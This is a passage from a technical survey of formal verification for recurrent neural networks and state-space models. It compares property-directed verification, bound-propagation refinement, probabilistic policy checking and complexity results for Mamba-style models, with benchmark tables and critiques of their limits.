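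| Workplace 2015 | 3 | 0.48 | 1.11 | 621 | 87 |
| High school 2011 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 627 | 91 |
| Hospital | 7 | 0.24 | 0.006 | 615 | 36 |
| Conference | 71 | 1.51 | 0.33 | 876 | 38 |

SMC and PDV took about the same time, averaging 0.48 and 0.41 seconds. SMC's counterexamples had a median length of 3 and an average of about 13, which is almost entirely due to the 71-letter counterexample for the conference. AAMC took more than ten minutes each time to find an error that PDV found in about a second or less.

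A counterexample of length 2 is a pair of people who never met but whom the network accepts as a chain. This is a real error because it could lead to a needless warning, but it is unsurprising, since the training data contained no chains shorter than five. Of the 21 counterexamples that the three methods found, only two have lengths within the training range. Both came from SMC, for the high school and the hospital.

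Errors this shallow are weak evidence of PDV's ability to learn. With a two-state draft, the model checker can do little more than propose a short forbidden word. Trying all pairs would also have found these errors, since 100 people form fewer than 10,000 ordered pairs, which is less than the number of words in a single random test.

A harder version of the experiment would change the property to allow every chain of fewer than five people, so that only errors on longer chains count. This would make the property automaton about five times as large. The property could also cover the order of the meetings. The automaton would then have to track the current person and the earliest time the infection could have reached them, which would take at most about two states per recorded meeting.

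### Robustness around a single word

Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested robustness to small changes in a word on four languages:

- words of even length over two letters;
- words made of a's and b's between two c's;
- a simple communication protocol, the alternating-bit protocol;
- sequences of actions on an e-commerce website.

In the first two languages, a change replaces one letter with another. In the last two, it inserts a dummy letter that should have no effect. For each language, the experiments used 100 accepted and 100 rejected words, mostly 50 to 500 letters long, and allowed up to five changes. Both ε and γ were 0.01.

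All the networks had 100% accuracy, and all methods reported that they were robust. On the first two languages, property-directed verification (PDV) took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 seconds for sampling random variants of the word and 32.5 seconds for sampling them from an automaton for the neighbourhood. On the other two languages, PDV usually took between 10 and 20 seconds regardless of word length, whereas the time for sampling grew in proportion to the length.

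The sample counts probably also explain part of this difference. With these settings, PDV's first random test needs 530 words. If the two sampling methods followed the published algorithm, they had to test about 26,500 words.

A bigger problem is the definition of robustness, which requires that a word drawn at random from all words have a probability below ε of being a misclassified neighbour. With a two-letter alphabet, a word of 50 letters has about 2.4 million neighbours with up to five replaced letters. Since there are 2^50 words of this length, these neighbours together have a probability of less than 3 in a billion, so a network could misclassify all of them and still count as robust with ε = 0.01.

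The two sampling methods draw words from the neighbourhood, so their results are meaningful. PDV's verdict has some value too, because the model checker confirms that the learned DFA classifies the whole neighbourhood correctly. But the statistical guarantee adds nothing unless PDV also draws its random words from the neighbourhood.

The tests also included no network that failed, so they compare how quickly the methods approve a network but don't show whether PDV would find a harmful change faster than sampling. Perfect test accuracy doesn't rule out such changes, since Muškardin's networks had it and still misclassified some words.

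### Tests by other groups

One research group ran all the PDV experiments and also implemented the methods it compared PDV with. The group's code is public, but no independent replication or larger test of PDV on RNNs seems to have appeared since 2022. Pellen and colleagues' study of black-box checking is larger but included no RNNs.

The closest independent work is the checker that learns only the violations. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Mayr, Yovine and Visca, developed it further for sequence classifiers. The checker uses a different algorithm from PDV, so its results neither confirm nor contradict PDV's numbers.

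Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, object that PDV's sampled results are only approximations and can't establish whether a region of inputs is robust. Their own tool computes the sets of outputs that a ReLU network can produce from a set of input sequences of bounded length. If a requirement fails for some inputs, the tool also uses random sampling to estimate how often it holds. In one test over three steps, the estimate was 17.4% of the permitted inputs. The tool therefore avoids sampling only when checking whether a requirement holds for every input.

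A 2023 competition called TAYSIR gives a better idea of how automata learning copes with networks from outside a research group. The organisers supplied trained RNNs and transformers, and the entrants had to extract simple models from them. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe the winning entry. The track for yes-or-no classifiers had 11 networks, with mixed results:

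- Five networks behaved like DFAs with 2 to 9 states.
- One matched an 18-state DFA almost perfectly, but stronger tests found many further differences.
- One still had an error rate of 0.075% with 7,708 states, compared with 0.12% for a DFA with 200 states.
- Three did not behave like any DFA, though Muškardin and colleagues stopped the learning early and got approximations with error rates of at most 0.014%.
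- For the last one, the learning would have run practically forever, and stopping it later did not make the DFA more accurate.

The competition set no properties to check, so it did not test PDV. PDV can finish with a draft that is far from equivalent to the network, as it did on the one-unit counter, so it might do well on some of the difficult cases. Adding properties to these 11 networks would give PDV a benchmark that its developers did not design.

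Recent work has moved towards richer models than DFAs. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts grammars for languages with nested brackets. An earlier method searched an RNN's internal states for counterexamples. Da Silva and Yovine instead use random sampling, and the number of samples grows from one test to the next as it does in PDV. Their version needs only the network's accept-or-reject outputs, so it also works on transformers.

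Another limitation of the earlier method was that it assumed the network rejects every word with unmatched brackets, and never ran the network on one. da Silva and Yovine added queries on such words and tested the method with and without them on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. With the queries, the learned automaton grew from 2 states to as many as 53, because the transformer accepted some unbalanced words. A requirement on XML tags is meant to catch this kind of error, but a surrogate built on the assumption that such errors don't occur would pass the check.

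## How far the checks scale

The synthetic benchmarks for PDV used an alphabet of five letters, and the final automata had 26 states on average. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary may contain 50,000 of them.

### Larger alphabets

An alphabet of five letters gives 48.8 million words of length 11. At the speed of the SMC experiments, about 3,100 queries per second, trying them all would take about four and a half hours. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 125 trillion words of length 3, and trying those at the same speed would take about 1,300 years.

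L* also slows down with a larger alphabet, because it has to find the next state for each state and letter. A 26-state DFA has 130 such transitions over five letters and 1.3 million over 50,000 tokens. With 50,000 tokens, even the first one-state draft takes 50,001 queries, one for the empty word and one for each token. That is more than the 28,318 queries PDV made in an average run on the synthetic benchmarks.

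Random sampling needs no more words for a larger alphabet at the same ε and γ, but each sample covers much less. The first test draws about 16,600 words with an average of nine letters. With a five-letter alphabet, each of the 25 possible pairs of neighbouring letters occurs more than 5,000 times. With 50,000 tokens, each token occurs about three times, and the sample contains about 0.005% of the possible pairs.

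An engineer can shrink the alphabet by grouping letters that the requirement treats alike. The XML requirement, for instance, only distinguishes the tags from everything else. But the network may treat two letters in the "everything else" group differently, so a query with one doesn't establish the result for the other.

In speech and handwriting recognition, the inputs are real numbers, so the alphabet is infinite. Khmelnitsky and colleagues propose register automata as surrogates for such cases. A register automaton has finitely many states and a few registers, each of which can store a letter and compare it with later ones. To check that a word ends with the letter it began with, a DFA over 50,000 tokens needs 100,001 states, because it has to track the first token and whether the latest one matches it, while a register automaton needs three states and one register. This reduction depends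 on the network treating letters mainly as "same" or "different", so a network that has learned something separate about each token has no such compact description.

### Errors that feed back

The number of variables in a MILP problem grows in proportion to the length of the run. Bound propagation does not need a MILP solver, but the approximation error from each step carries over to the next.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies its hidden state by a fixed matrix A and adds a weighted input at each step. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies interval bounds for such classifiers when every input can vary slightly. Each step multiplies the width of the intervals by at most the norm of A, here the largest sum of absolute values in a row, then adds a fixed amount for the new input.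 If that amount is 0.01, the width never exceeds 0.1 with a factor of 0.9, but can reach 11.6 after 50 steps with a factor of 1.1. With a training penalty that pushed the norm below 1, Thapliyal could certify 59% of toxic-comment examples, up from 41%.

For one hidden unit, a norm of 1 is the exact limit of what can be certified, as Thapliyal says, but this isn't true in general. Suppose A rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. The absolute values in each of its rows sum to 1.2, so the intervals can grow by 20% per step even though the real states stay bounded. This happens because the intervals don't record how the two components depend on each other. For a linear model, a program can avoid this by computing the effect of each input on the final output separately. That method doesn't work for an RNN with ReLU or tanh units.

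Lin and Hong try to remove the most damaging errors. If a ReLU unit's input can range from l < 0 to u > 0, their method bounds the unit's output between two parallel lines that are −lu/(u − l) apart. For an input between −0.04 and 0.09, the gap is about 0.028. The recurrent weights carry this gap into every later step, where new gaps add to it.

Splitting a ReLU's input interval at zero gives two cases, and the ReLU is linear in each. The program recomputes the later bounds for each case and certifies the input only if both succeed. In Lin and Hong's worked example, the first attempt fails because the correct class's score is at least 0.18 but another class's may be as high as 0.21. After one split, the correct class's lower bound exceeds the other class's upper bound in both cases (0.23 against 0.19, and 0.27 against 0.17), so the program certifies the input.

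Every further split can double the number of cases, so the program must choose which hidden units to split. It ranks the units at all time steps with SHAP, which estimates how much each value contributes to a network's output. It then takes the five highest-ranked units whose intervals cross zero and splits them from earliest to latest, because an early split tightens all later bounds. For LSTMs, whose gates are smooth curves, it searches for the split point that minimizes the area between the bounds.

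The tests used 50 images from CIFAR10, cut into sequences, and 50 handwritten digits from MNIST, recorded as pen strokes. The network's verdict had to stay the same when every step of the input changed by up to a given radius. The program raised the radius in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary bounds failed, then tried refinement at that radius. These are the numbers of inputs that refinement certified, out of 50 unless stated otherwise:

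| Data | Steps | Activation | 16 units | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | ReLU | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 |
| CIFAR10 | 8 | tanh | 35 | 28 | 30 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | ReLU | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | tanh | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Strokes | 30 | ReLU | 20 | 24 | 10 |
| Strokes | 30 | tanh | 30 | 19 | 9 |
| Strokes | 45 | ReLU | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Strokes | 45 | tanh | 16 | 9 | 6 |

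On CIFAR10, refinement turned 63% of the failed proofs into successful ones at 8 steps and 26% at 32 steps. With 128 units, it succeeded on at most 6 of the 50 stroke sequences at any length. Five splits remove a smaller share of the total error when the sequence is longer or the network wider. A success shows only that the provable radius grew by at least 0.001, a modest gain.

Refinement took longer than the ordinary bounds at every sequence length, and both slowed down as the sequences grew. Tanh networks took longer than ReLU networks because the program has to recompute their curved bounds in every case. The SHAP ranking also slowed down with sequence length, but checking the cases took the most time. On small LSTMs that read seven steps, refinement certified 8 to 15 of 50 inputs.

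These experiments test the robustness of the final verdict. Checking a temporal requirement would have the same problem, because the checker would compare the same widening bounds with the requirement at each step.

### Languages that outgrow finite automata

L* may keep adding states forever when the network's language isn't regular. How fast the DFAs it proposes grow depends on what the network has to remember. To match equal numbers of a's and b's on all words of up to 100 letters, a DFA needs about 100 states. To match five kinds of brackets nested up to ten deep, it needs 12.2 million, because it has to remember which brackets are open and in what order.

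A context-free grammar describes the same language in seven rules, with no depth limit. A text is empty, two texts in a row, or a text inside one of the five kinds of brackets. Barbot, Bollig and colleagues extracted such grammars from RNNs in 2021 by learning tree automata, which read the nested structure of a word instead of its letters from left to right. Their search for test words resembled the network-guided search that Khmelnitsky and colleagues later tried in PDV.

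PDV's model-checking step can use a context-free grammar in place of the DFA it checks if the requirement is still a DFA, because it is decidable whether a regular language contains a context-free one. For a requirement DFA with m states, the standard construction replaces each grammar symbol with up to m² copies. This gives up to 100 copies for 10 states and up to about a million for the 1,024 states for ten XML tags. If the requirement were also a context-free grammar, containment would be undecidable in general.

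### Do trained networks behave like small automata?

These worst cases matter less if training tends to produce networks that behave like small automata. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025), in *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, tested this for requirements on infinite runs. They translated LTL formulas for lifts, arbiters and traffic lights into 27 deterministic Büchi automata with between 3 and 105 states. Such an automaton accepts an infinite word if its run visits accepting states infinitely often.

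An RNN can't read an infinite word, so Pert and colleagues used words with a beginning u followed by a block v that repeats forever. They wrote each one as u, a separator and a single copy of v. For each automaton, they trained a network with one layer of 256 units on encoded words of 2 to 64 symbols, then tested it on words of up to 512 symbols.

On words longer than those in training, 23 networks had more than 99.9% accuracy and two more had at least 98%. The number of states made no significant difference to accuracy. This result is stronger than it looks, because a DFA for the encoded words can be much larger than the Büchi automaton. The DFA must track where v leads from every state the run might be in when v repeats.

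The other two networks averaged 81.5% and 76.8%. Both scored perfectly on shorter words but fell to 50% on long ones, starting at about 300 symbols for one and 345 for the other. Both target automata had an accepting state that a run can never leave, and Pert and colleagues suspect that the networks eventually lost the information that a run had reached it.

PDV's random sampling would rarely produce words of 300 or more letters. With a stopping probability of 0.1, about 2 in 100 trillion words are that long, compared with about 5% at 0.01.

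The results are only accuracies on sampled words, 512 for each length, and Pert and colleagues trained each network once. They also left out automata with more than 200 states because generating data from them took too long. Even if a network matches a small automaton on every test word, describing its rare errors could take a much larger automaton, as it did for Muškardin's networks.

### Estimating how often a policy fails

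Another way to handle larger problems is to accept an estimate instead of a proof. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces RNN-ProVe, a method for controllers that learned by trial and error. It fixes one situation, such as an agent standing next to an obstacle. The agent's hidden state depends on how the agent reached that situation, so the method estimates the share of possible hidden states in which the network chooses a forbidden action.

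During training, the program records which hidden states occur in which situations. It trains a classifier on these records to predict whether a hidden state is feasible. It then draws random hidden states, keeps those the classifier labels feasible and runs the controller on them. The stated error margin is the sum of the classifier's measured error, the uncertainty of that measurement and the sampling error. For example, 1% plus 2% plus 2% gives a margin of 5%, and about 10,400 samples for each 2% term are enough for 99.9% confidence.

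The tests used GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. In the navigation tasks, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles, and in the box tasks two agents had to push a box together. The table compares RNN-ProVe, at 99% confidence and with a million samples, with an adapted bound-propagation method:

| Task | GRU units | RNN-ProVe: violations | RNN-ProVe: seconds | Bounds: violations | Bounds: seconds |
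|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.43% | 216 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 0.02 | 13.01% | 1,051 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 0.02 | none | over 2,700 |
| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | 1.73% ± 2.12 | 0.05 | not run | not run |

The classifier greatly affects the measured violation rate. Without it, sampling on the smallest grid gave a rate of 23.87%, because most random hidden states can't occur in a real run. The running times of a few hundredths of a second presumably don't include training the classifier.

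RNN-ProVe does not guarantee that violations are absent. The estimate for the 16 × 16 grid is consistent with both no violations and a rate of 3.4%. The percentages are shares of the hidden-state space, so a violation that covers 1% of that space could occur in far more or far fewer than 1% of real runs.

"Feasible" is also less exact than the formula suggests. With discrete observations, runs of a given length lead to only finitely many hidden states, so a random real vector will practically never be one of them. The classifier therefore accepts vectors that resemble recorded ones. Its error on recorded data may differ from its error on the random vectors the method draws, but the published proof treats the two as the same.

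The method checks one decision at a time. It can check "the agent never pushes into an obstacle" if the user covers every situation, but a requirement such as "the agent returns to its charger before its battery is empty" would also need the state of a property automaton.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba, which some language models use instead of a transformer, are also recurrent. Each layer computes its new hidden state by multiplying the old one by a gate and adding a term for the current input. The gate is a fixed matrix in the older S4 design. In Mamba, it depends on the input but acts on each hidden number separately, which is why theorists call such models diagonal.

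This simpler update doesn't make verification easy. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, asked when an algorithm can decide whether such a model accepts any word:

| Restriction | Complexity for diagonal models |
|---|---|
| none | undecidable |
| precision grows with the logarithm of the word's length | undecidable |
| at most n letters, with work measured relative to n | NP-complete |
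| fixed number of bits per number | PSPACE-complete |

The first two results use a model that reads a list of steps and accepts only if the list is a correct, complete run of a machine with two counters. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine ever halts.

If a model stores each number in b bits and accepts at least one word, it accepts a word of at most 2^(2Ldb) letters, where L is the number of layers and d is the number of hidden values per layer. For two layers of 16 eight-bit values, this bound is 2^512, so exhaustive search is again infeasible.

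The property automaton causes less trouble here. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows how to turn an LTLf formula in past form directly into layers of a diagonal model. The main operator is "since", where "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one step ago. One hidden number can store this, with a gate that is 1 when φ holds and 0 otherwise. For the XML requirement, this gives one number per tag name, as in the encoding with on/off units. An engineer could attach these layers to the network, just as a DFA's units can be added to an RNN.

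Alsmann and colleagues also prove that a diagonal model with fixed precision and non-negative gates can't recognise the set of words that consist of an even number of a's. When such a model reads the same letter repeatedly, its output eventually stops changing. Any such model trained on this task must therefore misclassify some word, and that word is a counterexample to one of the two inclusion checks.

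*A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) gives a bound that is the most relevant result so far for proofs about trained models. In the paper's version of Mamba, each hidden number moves part of the way towards a target c at every step, and both c and the size of the move depend on the input. If the hidden number starts between −M and M and c always lies in that interval, the hidden number stays there too. The interval is therefore an inductive invariant for runs of any length, and a program can compute M from the weights without a search.

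The harder question is how far apart two runs can drift when their inputs differ slightly. The size of each move depends on a timescale that the model computes from the input. Suppose that the timescales of the two runs differ by at most a factor of e^ρ at each step and the targets by at most η. Then, from a common start, the hidden numbers never differ by more than

η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.02 at any sequence length. Earlier analyses measured the difference between timescales instead of their ratio, and their bounds can grow with every step. At 5,000 steps, such a bound was about 540 times as large as the ratio-based one on one trained model and nearly 20,000 times as large on another, which used Mamba's timescale function.

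Both models were small, with two blocks of 128 channels and 16 hidden numbers per channel, and were trained on one day of stock-market orders. The bounds for a whole block were still between 300,000 and 3.2 million times larger than any change a targeted attack could produce. Most of the excess comes from assuming the worst case at every stage of the block. The bounds that Humphries and Midgley computed around a specific input were at most 12.7 times the change the attack found, but they don't cover other inputs.

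The bounds also apply to only one block at a time and don't cover temporal requirements. Hosseini and colleagues' definitions cover Mamba in principle, but nobody seems to have published a check of a temporal property on a trained Mamba model. One obstacle for a MILP solver is that the gate multiplies the hidden state. Because both vary, their product isn't piecewise linear, and the solver needs an approximation that adds error at each step.

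PDV would avoid this obstacle, at least for a Mamba classifier with a small alphabet.

### The largest networks checked so far

The LSTMs in Khmelnitsky and colleagues' synthetic benchmarks appear to be the largest recurrent networks checked against a temporal property. The sizing rule for these networks allows up to four layers of 600 units, or about 10 million weights. Mamba-130M, a small language model, has about 13 times as many.

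The networks verified by exact proofs have been much smaller. The Lunar Lander controller had 64 recurrent units, and its proofs covered at most ten steps. The Cart Pole controllers, whose proofs covered runs of any length, had at most 32 units.

A larger network makes each PDV query slower but doesn't by itself require more queries, so 10 million weights is only the largest size tried. Exact proofs, however, are limited by the solver's running time, and the solver already timed out on some checks of the 32-unit Cart Pole network.
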